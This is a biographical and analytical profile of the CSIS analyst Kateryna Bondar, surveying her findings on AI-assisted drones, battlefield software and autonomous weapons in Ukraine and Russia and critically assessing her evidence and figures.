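# Kateryna Bondar: her career and her work on military AI in Ukraine and Russia

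## Who is Kateryna Bondar, and how did she come to study military AI?

Kateryna Bondar is a Ukrainian analyst of military technology. She works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as a senior fellow in its Wadhwani AI Center. She writes about how the armed forces of Ukraine and Russia use AI, mainly in drones and in the software commanders use to direct their forces. She previously worked on government reform in Kyiv for most of a decade, including time at the Ministry of Defence.

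Her readers include defence policymakers and journalists. The US Air Force hosts a copy of her 2024 report, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, on its website. She testified to Congress in December 2025, and CSIS's *In the News* page lists her April 2026 essay in the New York Times. The Washington Post, CNN and Business Insider all cited her in the last three months of 2025.

Part of the appeal of Bondar's work is her access to people in Ukraine's armed forces. In 2025 she told the journalist Scott Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that she had written that year's report on Ukraine to give an objective account of what was in use. She had worked in the Ministry of Defence and still knew many people in the armed forces, who kept telling her that the press was exaggerating the role of AI: "we're so far from real killer robots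 and AI wars." These contacts are also a reason for some care in reading her work, as she served the government whose forces she assesses and clearly sympathises with Ukraine. She told Nover that Ukraine had finally recognised its advantage over Russia in software, though she qualified this with "I hope and I think."

(A psychologist of the same name, at Kryvyi Rih State Pedagogical University, held a research fellowship in 2024–2025 that NetIAS, a network of institutes for advanced study, lists online. She is a different person.)

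### Reform work in Kyiv

Bondar came to military AI from international relations and public work rather than from engineering or the army. According to CSIS, she earned bachelor's and master's degrees in international relations at Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv and later worked at Microsoft as a financial control manager. She moved into public work after the Revolution of Dignity, the mass protests that drove President Viktor Yanukovych from office in February 2014.

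The governments that followed had promised large reforms to voters and foreign lenders, but the civil service was short of people who could carry them out. To help fill the gap, they set up small project offices alongside it. Bondar joined the one at the National Reforms Council, a body under the president where ministers, parliamentary leaders and civic groups agreed on priorities. She also worked in the Ministry of Finance's Reform Support Team, which started in 2016 and set out its record in the ministry's *Summary of 1000 Days* (2019). The team had about two dozen members, many of them from banks, consultancies and technology firms, and worked on taxes, customs, state-owned banks and social policy. Thirteen countries and the European Union funded the team through an account that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development manages. Because donors could pay for someone to work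 inside a Ukrainian ministry for years, job titles from the period are hard to interpret.

Bondar coordinated social reform, mostly of pensions. Her group of three ran the drafting of a new pension law and the talks about it with the International Monetary Fund, made forecasts for each proposal, and suggested the indexation mechanism (the rule by which pensions rise over time) that went into the law in autumn 2017. By the team's count, the reform raised 10.2 million of the country's 11.7 million pensions and changed 29 legislative acts. The group also worked on a platform to check social payments automatically for fraud. The team's brochure about its own achievements is weak evidence of their effect, but it gives a fair idea of the job, which was to keep ministries and international lenders in agreement on a technical text. Bondar was also interested in innovation. Stanford University's Center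 on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) noted in *Three Years, Three New Leaders* that she had helped ministries draft a plan to support it, with proposals on law, funding and infrastructure.

### Inside the Ministry of Defence

Her first documented defence work was for PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the accounting and consulting firm, where she was a senior project manager and ran technical assistance projects in the Ministry of Defence. Technical assistance is aid in the form of expertise. Typically, a donor pays a contractor whose staff help a ministry change how it works.

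Sources disagree about the dates. CSIS dates her work in the two reform bodies to 2014–2018. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a Washington foundation funded by Congress, ends that period in 2017 in its profile *Kateryna Bondar* and places her at PwC from 2017 to 2019. When Stanford CDDRL announced its fellows for autumn 2019, it still described her as a member of the Reform Support Team and did not mention PwC. The student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, did the same in *Ukrainian emerging leaders learn about reforms, improve leadership skills at Stanford* (2020).

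Outdated text probably explains most of this. STEM is FEM's *Kateryna Bondar*, a speaker's biography from after her Stanford year, repeats Stanford's paragraphs almost word for word, still in the present tense. It also credits her with all three projects that Stanford had announced for three different fellows. Stanford may well have reused an older text in the same way. The finance ministry's brochure, which lists her on the team, looks back over three years and could include people who had since left. I would put the changeover in late 2017 or 2018, perhaps with some overlap, though the exact date makes no difference to her later work.

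Her position at the Ministry of Defence matters more, because her authority rests partly on it. The Carnegie Endowment's profile *Kateryna Bondar* describes her as a former adviser to the defence and finance ministries. She told Nover that she "worked in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defense." The Org's *Kateryna Bondar* is a weak source, from a website that aggregates staff profiles. It lists her as a project lead and adviser to the minister from 2017 to 2019, the same years that NED gives for her time at PwC. A minister's adviser works for the minister, while a PwC manager works for a contractor and has a client to satisfy, but the two jobs may have been one post under two names. None of these organisations names the minister, the projects or the donor, and none connects the work with drones or AI. It is safe to say that she worked in the ministry for a year or two, at least partly as an outside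 manager.

### Stanford, the war and Washington

In September 2019 Bondar went to Stanford for the Ukrainian Emerging Leaders Program, a ten-month fellowship that took three Ukrainians that year. She studied innovation policy. In spring 2020 her classes moved online because of the pandemic, which also led to the cancellation of a conference on Ukraine that she had spent months helping to organise.

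After Stanford she advised the Ukrainian government. CSIS says she was responsible for carrying out reforms in defence, the financial sector and innovation. NED calls her a special advisor and adds that she worked on cooperation with international financial institutions. The role looks like her earlier work as a coordinator on pensions, with defence added. Neither organisation gives dates for the post, but The Org lists it as 2020–2022.

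According to NED, after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 she helped the military intelligence agencies of Ukraine's Western allies exchange information, and managed parts of the G7 countries' financial support for Ukraine. CSIS leaves both out of its biography of her. NED doesn't name the agencies or give any sums or dates. That is unsurprising for intelligence liaison, but it means outsiders can't judge how senior her liaison role was or how much she saw.

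Her Washington career began with a fellowship in a forum on democracy. NED's *Penn Kemble Fellows 2023-2024* lists her in that year's class, alongside State Department officers, congressional staff and two CSIS employees. In December 2023, the Carnegie Endowment published her paper on integrating Ukraine's arms industry with the West's. She joined CSIS in 2024, as an associate fellow if The Org is right, and her report on Ukraine's military AI came out the same year.

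AI first appears in her record at this point. The Carnegie paper dealt with joint ventures between arms manufacturers, and none of her posts in Kyiv had AI in its description. She brought to the subject a knowledge of how ministries work, long experience with donors, and contacts she could ask about the front. That background suits questions about who adopts a technology and why, but it is less obvious preparation for judging how well a particular algorithm performs.

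The center she joined has studied AI's effects on national security, economic competition and international governance since 2023. Its staff publish reports, testify to Congress, brief officials privately and talk regularly with AI companies, according to CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page. Bondar was still a fellow in April 2026, when she recorded the CSIS podcast episode *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, which covers her background for nearly seven minutes before turning to the war. By June she was a senior fellow. Her work there that autumn included a September event and an October podcast on the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, and Lee and Bondar's *Learning Without Bleeding* (2026), a commentary on China.

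### The terms her work depends on

An **FPV drone** ("first-person view") is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies using video from its camera. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bondar described the standard kit as a simple four-rotor aircraft, a remote control station and a pair of goggles. By her figures, the drone costs between $200 and $1,000 and flies five to fifteen kilometres. It has grown from seven-inch models in 2022 to thirteen-inch ones in 2024 and 2025 because units keep adding equipment. They can fit it with a bomb for attacks, a better camera for scouting or a radio relay to link other drones. It also saves less labour than it appears to. In *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS brief of June 2026, Bondar and Matt Mande put the crew behind a single FPV strike at three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether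 to attack.

All of this depends on a radio link, which **electronic warfare** is meant to break. Jamming drowns the signal in noise, while spoofing feeds the drone a false one so that it mistakes its position. A drone that loses its link usually drifts off course or falls. One remedy is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds behind it. Manufacturers claim ranges of 40 or 50 kilometres, though the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. Another remedy is an onboard chip that can do some of the pilot's work after the signal is lost. Bondar regards this as the main use of AI on such drones, which is why a specialist in AI spends so much time on jamming.

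**Autonomy** is a system's ability to reach a goal with little or no supervision in complex, unpredictable conditions. A fully autonomous drone would take a goal from its operator, then plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. Most of the systems Bondar documents are only partly autonomous. Their software may hold a course or pick out a vehicle in a video image, while a person does the rest.

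The term **autonomous weapon system** is narrower. The US Defense Department's directive defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition depends on what the person still has to do, regardless of the hardware. A drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres towards a target does not qualify if its pilot chose the target. Bondar and Mande argue to the Pentagon that the term should also cover software that selects targets and commands other weapons, but the official definition is the usual one.

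With a **human in the loop**, a person makes or confirms the decision to strike. Specialists distinguish this from a human *on* the loop, who watches a system that will strike unless somebody stops it. The hardware can be the same in both cases. Bondar told Nover that a drone with one chip for recognising targets and another for flying could in principle find and attack a target alone, but that Ukrainian forces do not allow it to. Her own usage is looser than the textbook definition. In the same interview she described the Ukrainian rule first as a person's ability to step in and stop a strike, and a little later as a person's final confirmation of it. Only the second puts a human in the loop. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon can still count as autonomous if a person can stop its strikes but does not have to confirm them.

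### Main publications

- December 2023: *Arsenal of Democracy: Integrating Ukraine Into the West's Defense Industrial Base*
- 2024: *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*
- 2025: *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*
- June 2025: *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*
- July 2025: *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*
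- October 2025: *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital*
- December 2025: *From Production to Procurement: How Europe and Ukraine are Transforming Defense Supply Chains* (testimony)
- 2026: *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*
- April 2026: *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*
- June 2026: *Defining Autonomy: Why Software, Not Drones, Will Decide the Next War* (with Matt Mande)
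- October 2026: *Learning Without Bleeding: China's Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (with Lilly Min-Chen Lee)

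## What has she found about AI in Ukraine's armed forces?

Bondar's main finding is that AI helps Ukrainian soldiers with particular tasks but does not yet replace them in combat. She bases this on two long reports she wrote, one from 2024 on the institutions behind Ukraine's military AI and one from March 2025 on the weapons themselves. Most of her evidence is what soldiers, officials and manufacturers told her. It supports her general conclusion well but is weaker support for her figures, including the most striking one, that AI guidance raises a drone's chance of a successful strike from 10–20% to 70–80%.

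### Volunteer software and a permissive state

In 2024 Bondar described AI on the front line as largely experimental and mostly a source of information for people. She sorted its uses into six areas: autonomy, open-source intelligence, command and control, mine clearance, training and damage assessment. Little of this came from a government plan. After Russia first invaded in 2014, volunteers from Ukraine's technology industry built 11 systems to help soldiers follow the battle and direct fire, and some spread to almost every unit that could use them. By her account, 90 to 95% of artillery units use Kropyva, a fire-control app that a volunteer group developed in 2014.

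Delta is a shared digital map of the battlefield that a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka started in 2016. It combines reports from drones, satellites, cameras, scouts and informants in occupied territory, so that a commander can see enemy positions on a phone or tablet. The military was also developing an official rival, Dzvin, but bureaucracy and corruption held it back. The military formally introduced Dzvin in 2022, but few units used it. Officials from across the military told Bondar that Delta had become the standard and Dzvin no longer mattered. The Ministry of Defence took over Delta in 2023, and a year later Delta's developers began adding AI, first to identify enemy forces in video and text.

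Delta began without any AI. The volunteers put the army's information into digital form, which later gave developers data to train models on. This argument is the most persuasive in the 2024 report because it explains how Ukraine could adopt AI so quickly after 2022 without a plan.

The state mostly bought what companies made and removed obstacles for them. It raised the profit margin it allowed drone makers from 1% to 25%, and set out to cut the approval time for new weapons from more than two years to about 45 days. Brave1, a government platform for defence start-ups, had awarded 299 grants by September 2024, worth an average of about $22,000. The Ministry of Digital Transformation announced it would not propose rules for AI in defence. Bondar saw this permissiveness as one reason for Ukraine's rapid progress.

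She was more critical of Ukraine's lack of a long-term strategy, which she blamed on weak management across government and political leaders' inexperience with war. Many volunteer teams still depended on donations, and government bodies competed for resources. Executives also told her that Ukraine's lead was shrinking. Russian forces had once needed a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation, but now sometimes needed only two or three days.

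Her count of companies developing military AI is less reliable. She wrote that it had grown from about two dozen in early 2022 to more than a thousand in 2024, but she also cited a study for the digital ministry that found only 243 AI companies of any kind in Ukraine. The larger number probably includes drone makers that use a little AI.

### What the software does

Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield."

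Ukrainian commanders would like machines to replace their soldiers in direct combat, since Russia has far more soldiers. The people Bondar interviewed shared this aim, though nobody had written it into a strategy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The attack was unmanned but not autonomous, because people controlled the machines from a distance. Bondar found that the Ukrainian military uses the two terms interchangeably, so a weapon that Kyiv calls autonomous may still be controlled by a person.

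She found that Ukraine's armed forces use AI for intelligence analysis, automatic target recognition and navigation. In intelligence analysis, software sorts more material than people have time to look at. The Delta system takes in tens of terabytes a day. A ministry team called Avengers trains models to find Russian equipment in drone footage, and AI ranks live video feeds so that analysts first watch those showing fighting or large troop movements. Analysts still do most of the classifying and logging.

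Other systems work with sound and text. Zvook uses a network of microphones to detect drones and missiles, and typically puts them on Delta's map within 12 seconds. Griselda transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian communications. Bondar wrote in her summary that AI replaces 99% of human labour in this kind of work, but she explains only in the body of the study that the figure is an estimate by Griselda's founder.

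Automatic target recognition does a similar job on board the drone. The software scans the camera image for possible targets, classifies each one, for example as a tank or a person, and tracks it. Bondar reported that the range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. Fog, snow, darkness and dense buildings all make recognition harder. She credited AI with recognising decoys and camouflaged targets that fool the human eye, but she also wrote that decoys and camouflage can confuse the software, so developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage. In early 2025 the systems in use could recognise and follow an object, but they did not yet recommend which one to attack.

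Last-mile navigation takes over after a person has chosen the target. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target on the video feed and locks on to it. The software then tracks the target and steers towards it without needing the radio link, correcting for wind and the target's movement. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot flying by hand loses the drone just before impact. Even without jamming, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, which is too long for a pilot to follow a fast vehicle. With the software, the drone will probably hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

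Software flies Ukraine's long-range drones along much of a planned route deep into Russia, past jammers and air defences. With one of these drones, the Lyutyi, a person then steers most of the final approach. The Lyutyi reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries.

Firms keep the software small mainly because most of these drones fly only once. "Most of the time it's a one-way ticket," Bondar told Nover, so there is no point in putting an expensive chip on board. Small models run on cheap chips and need less data, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its methods. They can also be more accurate. The Avengers team got better results from several models, each trained on one type of footage, than from one general model.

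Companies sell the software in add-on modules because a module that fits many kinds of drone can be sold to dozens of manufacturers and improved without redesigning the aircraft. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, had a module in serial production that cost about $50 to $100.

Drones with AI features were still rare. In 2024 the military began buying 10,000 of them, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. The true share may have been higher, since AI modules can also be fitted to ordinary drones, but it was still small when Bondar reported how well the modules worked.

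### How much does AI guidance help?

Bondar's interviewees say that ordinary FPV strikes succeed 10–20% of the time, and strikes by drones with autonomous navigation 70–80%. Highly skilled pilots flying by hand succeed 30–50% of the time. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit.

| Type of strike | Success rate | Drones per hit | Gain from switching to AI guidance |
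|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV strike | 10–20% | 5–10 | 3.5–8 times |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 1.4–2.7 times |
| AI guidance | 70–80% | about 1.3 | – |

Bondar describes the gain as three to four times. That is right only if 20% of ordinary strikes succeed, which is the top of her range; if 10% succeed, the gain is seven or eight times. She also writes that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine, which implies that about 12% of ordinary strikes succeed.

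The technology helps beginners most and skilled pilots much less. A Ukrainian instructor told CSIS that beginners can learn to use it in hours or even minutes. Such quick training may matter more than the extra accuracy to an army short of people.

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. Bondar writes that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the systems. People in a small industry can also repeat a number that nobody has measured. She does not say how many strikes the figures are based on, or whether AI drones were given to better crews or used against easier targets. "Success" is also loosely defined, since operators expect a hit only within what they call a "reasonable radius."

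The gain may also not be as large everywhere, because last-mile navigation cannot help a drone that never gets close enough to lock on. For 70–80% of drones to hit, at least that many must reach the target area. If ordinary drones get there equally often, their pilots must fail to hit with about 70% or more of those that arrive. That is plausible where jammers surround the target, but less so where they line the front and cut the link soon after launch. Some modules reduce the problem by holding the drone's course through a jammed zone.

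The modules could be worth buying even if the true gain is far smaller. Adding a $100 module to a $500 drone raises the price by a fifth, so the module pays for itself if it raises the success rate by more than a fifth, for example from 40% to 50%.

### Who decides to strike

Ukrainian forces keep people in charge of strikes mainly because they do not trust the software. Bondar told Nover that every branch she had spoken to said so. In one case the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but those who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. She called human confirmation a safety measure more than an ethical one, and said that ethics was not Ukraine's first priority. In the March study she added that operators cannot tell how the models reach their results, so they cannot predict what the models will do in combat.

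This restraint may not last, because objections based on the number of errors weaken as the software improves. Ukrainian law, which does not define autonomy or autonomous weapons, would not stop anyone from abandoning it. The digital ministry promises in its white paper to comply with international law, but the paper has no legal force.

Last-mile navigation also weakens human control. Bondar describes operators as able to override the software, but its main advantage is that it works without a radio link. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up in the last few seconds. The drone still does not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

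On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks near four Russian air bases. In CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published that month, Bondar explained that pilots had flown the drones remotely and that the operation was not fully autonomous. She wrote that AI had "likely" helped with stability and aim, but that nobody had publicly confirmed that it guided any strikes. Later in the paper she was less careful, and listed the precision of AI-enabled targeting among the operation's lessons.

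Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, also thought AI might have guided the final approach but noted that there was no direct evidence. Ukraine later claimed, without proving it, that the drones had used AI to find and strike their targets after losing signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Bondar and Borsari differed more on the damage. She wrote that the drones had struck more than 40 aircraft, while he cited open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged. His figure is a minimum, but she should have presented hers as a Ukrainian claim.

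### What has changed since

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published by the Institute for the Study of War the day after Spider's Web, is the closest outside check on the two reports. Its analysts judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. They cited both of Bondar's reports for this, so their agreement with her is only partly independent.

They also quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and was much less impressed than Bondar's interviewees. The manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away, which is half the average range Bondar gave. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and crews struggled to get four-rotor models within range. Meanwhile, both armies were turning to fibre-optic drones, which need no AI. On this evidence,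 Bondar's general conclusion was sound for early 2025, but her performance figures were probably optimistic.

The figure of one drone in 200 is now out of date. In January, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, described drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own. By July, the newsletter Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described Ukraine's AI drones as "pummeling Russian supply lines." In 2024, Bondar's interviewees expected that within a year or two drones would need a person only to confirm the strike, and that forecast looks about right.

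Her account of what Ukrainian commanders want has held up well. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that machines increasingly hold the front line. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said ground robots had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, according to *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (Gatopoulos and Arhirova). People may have been controlling many of those robots, as they were at Lyptsi.

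The same reporters interviewed Danylo Tsvok, head of a Defense AI Center that the ministry set up in 2026. The center partly addresses Bondar's complaint about poor coordination, but it is not itself a strategy. Tsvok thought that closely integrated hardware and software could secure the front within three to five years. He said the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy."

It is harder to say whether people still make every decision to strike. Bondar had found that autonomy was absent from the battlefield, but she has since concluded that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous system in combat. On the Ukrainian side, Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported in October that Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. An undated Radio Svoboda report by Vasyl Martyshchenko and a colleague is headlined,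 in translation, "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator." This could mean that the software chooses the target, or only that no operator is involved in the last few seconds after a pilot has locked on, which Bondar had already described in March 2025.

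## What has she found about Russia and China?

Bondar's reports on Russia describe an army that failed to build one large digital command system but did better with small tools, each made for a particular job and then copied across the force. In April 2026 she concluded that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat," a small attack drone called the V2U. The first finding is convincing because several kinds of evidence support it. The second is plausible but combines observations of different drones at different times. Her work on China is newer and is about what its military learns from watching the war in Ukraine.

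### How she studies Russia

Bondar doesn't have the contacts in the Russian army that she has in Ukraine's. For *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, her February 2026 paper for CSIS, she read Russian military journals, government publications and official media. She also followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups, some closed, where engineers and volunteers discuss the equipment they build for the war. For her April report on drones, she also read strategy documents and laws, interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, and asked foreign specialists on the Russian armed forces to check her technical interpretations.

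Official plans are good evidence of what the Kremlin wants, but they don't show that it will happen. Russia's AI strategy, for example, sets a target of raising national computing capacity about fourteenfold by 2030. The journals are most useful when contributors admit a Russian weakness, since they have little reason to invent one. In early 2025, Russian military scholars wrote that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones, and gave Delta as an example of what Ukraine already had.

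On Telegram, Bondar can follow faults and fixes almost as they happen, but developers may exaggerate their successes, and readers cannot check what she saw in closed groups. Ukrainian soldiers can describe how a drone behaved but not what its software was doing. Her evidence is therefore more reliable on which tools exist and how they spread than on how well they work.

### From one command system to many small tools

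Since the early 2000s, Russia's Ministry of Defence has been working on an automated system to connect every sensor, commander and weapon. The ministry wrote detailed technical standards and in 2013 adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, to replace Microsoft Windows. In the CSIS paper, Bondar mainly blames institutions for the lack of a working system. The ministry relies on Soviet-era research institutes that are good at making missiles and jammers but poor at developing software. They still gather users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires.

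A version for frontline units went into production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and it was easy to jam. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced another, Svod, in August 2025. Bondar could not tell whether it was new or a reworked older project.

Meanwhile, soldiers improvised with civilian apps. They used AlpineQuest, a map for hikers, to plan attacks until a copy containing spyware began sending out users' locations and files in early 2025. Drone crews streamed video over Discord, a chat platform for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, but many crews found ways around the ban because they had nothing as good.

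Glaz/Groza, a software package from an unknown developer, does part of this work more securely. A drone pilot puts the crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz, which runs on the drone's controller, calculates the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet. Groza, which runs on the tablet, calculates the range and direction for the guns, and an officer passes them to the crew. When the first round lands, the pilot marks the impact and Groza calculates the correction. Bondar writes that this cuts the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

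Little of that requires AI, but the digital tools produce data to train it on, as Delta does. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a database of drone strikes. The software links each pilot's footage to a personal number, which makes results harder to fake, and the footage goes into training sets for AI. Some of Bondar's evidence for this is a ministry video that she thinks is probably propaganda.

Russian military authors rate their AI on a technology readiness scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use). They put software for images, sound and other sensor data at 6 to 9, and software for text at 1 to 3. Bondar thinks this gap reflects a deliberate choice, because recognising targets is immediately useful and combat supplies plenty of footage to learn from. The 6 to 9 range is broad, since level 6 is only a prototype tested in realistic conditions. The weakness in text is a problem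 for headquarters, where commanders spend more than 55% of their time on documents.

In the summary of the paper, she writes that Russian developers are adapting open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, for military use, including France's Mistral, America's Llama and China's Qwen. In the body, however, she only predicts that the military "will likely pull from the same civilian stack," and her evidence on language models comes from civilian job advertisements and business practice. The prediction is reasonable, since an army can run such models on its own computers without anyone's permission.

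### Simple drones and ambitious ones

In her April report Bondar found the same pattern in drones. Kronshtadt, which makes the large Orion drone, said in 2021 that its Grom aircraft would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones that divided tasks among themselves. Two years later it announced a partnership with another firm to write swarm software, which Bondar takes as a sign that its own efforts had failed. The Grom was still in development in 2024. Ukrainian specialists who examined Orions found many commercial American parts but none of the computing hardware that advanced onboard AI usually needs. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

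Volunteers first built the Molniya drone in garages from foam and plywood. Reports of its use in combat began in May 2024, and the state later paid to mass-produce it. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and one with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. A Lancet, an established Russian attack drone with similar capabilities, costs around $50,000. Bondar reports that every mass-produced Molniya now has a basic form of last-mile navigation. Once the pilot has locked on to a target, the software follows whatever moving object stands out from the background, but it cannot tell a tank from a lorry.

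In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million, while the Lancets would have cost $20 million. Bondar gives no hit rates, so it is unclear which did more damage for the money. At these prices a Lancet costs ten times as much as a Molniya, so it would be equally good value if it were ten times as likely to destroy its target.

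She concludes that simple, robust AI "consistently outperforms" more ambitious designs. Four case studies are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially since she considers one of the systems, the V2U, both ambitious and dangerous. Kronshtadt also had problems largely unrelated to its ideas about AI, including sanctions, debt and a large aircraft that Ukraine repeatedly shot down. On a CSIS podcast that month, she made the more defensible argument that military AI "cannot be built, can only be grown."

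Bondar thinks Russia's drone force grows through training. Project Archangel, a volunteer drone school founded in 2022, opened centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, an elite unit whose pilots both fight and teach. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics, with more attacks on antennas and supply lines. The improvement is uneven, since some contract soldiers still reach the front after three weeks of training.

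In *From Shahed to Geran* (2026), Bondar and Nicole Errera traced similar changes in Russia's long-range attack drone, the Geran. In November 2023 a Geran flew with a mobile-phone modem and a power bank in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. The factory tested such improvised additions in combat, put the successful ones into production and dropped the rest. Bondar and Errera write that this cycle takes weeks rather than years. Russia launched 2,800 jet-powered drones in August 2026, according to Ukrainian air force figures in Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026).

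That November, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, put more emphasis on engineering capability. He argued in *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* that speed ultimately depends on capability built over years. The Geran's history also supports his argument. Russia bought the right to produce the drone from Iran in a $1.75 billion deal, and it could replace the Iranian navigation equipment because its own industry already knew how to make anti-jamming antennas.

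### Has Russia used a fully autonomous weapon?

The V2U carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and flies 40 to 60 kilometres. Bondar bases her claim about it on its parts and its behaviour. The V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile-phone networks, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other communication system, but each had an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running AI, and reportedly used YOLOv5, a freely available program for recognising objects in images.

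The missing modem shows only that nobody was controlling the drone in flight. A cruise missile also flies without an operator, towards a target that a person chose before launch. The computer makes it possible for the drone to choose a target, but it could also be there to help with navigation. Bondar herself writes later in the report that such components do not by themselves confirm autonomy. Her claim therefore depends on what people saw the drones do.

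Her main example is from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If the software decided to do this, the V2U meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. But a person could have directed the attack, because the seven drones probably had modems. V2Us that Ukrainians recovered over the next two months still had them, and the first ones without modems were recovered about five months after the attack. Nobody could have directed the version without a modem, but Bondar describes no particular strike by it.

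Witnesses could also have seen the drones circle and attack without knowing the drones' instructions. Someone would need the flight data or a recovered mission file to establish that the drones had left a planned mission, and Bondar mentions neither. Her links for the incident lead to a Ukrainian news site and a video.

The evidence for swarming is weaker. Groups of six or seven V2Us fly in formation, and if air defences hit one, the others scatter and regroup. Bondar suggests they recognise each other by markings painted on their wings. In the case study she calls this an inference she cannot confirm, but in the summary she lists it as observed behaviour.

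She also writes that the software recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification." This describes YOLOv5 poorly, since it labels each object it finds with a category, such as "car" or "person." The difference matters because a drone could be programmed to attack military lorries and leave cars alone only if it sorts objects into categories rather than reacting to movement.

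Bondar was stricter about the Lancet. Its maker, ZALA Aero, said one had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists watched the footage and thought the flight path looked like a human pilot's, and she accepted their view. She reports no similar check of the May attack.

The technical examinations she cites are Ukrainian, and several of the press reports pass on the findings of Ukrainian military intelligence, so their agreement adds little evidence. Ukraine may well be right, but it has an interest in drawing attention to autonomous Russian weapons that contain American chips. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using AI drones at scale, but Russia could still have used a few V2Us.

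The word "likely" in her summary is about right. Russia has probably used a drone in combat that can choose its own targets, but it is uncertain whether one has killed anyone without a person making the decision. In her introduction, however, Bondar omits "likely" and writes of "fully autonomous weapons systems deployed in the battlefield." She also says that Russia has kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties," but doesn't say how many people were killed or injured.

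### Whose parts are in the drones?

The V2U's Nvidia computer is American, and Bondar argues that this is typical of the parts that make AI possible. She used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts recovered from Russian weapons, which listed more than 5,350 parts by January 2026. From it she selected 705 drone parts that could help to run AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made roughly 56% of these parts, including about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the 705 parts.

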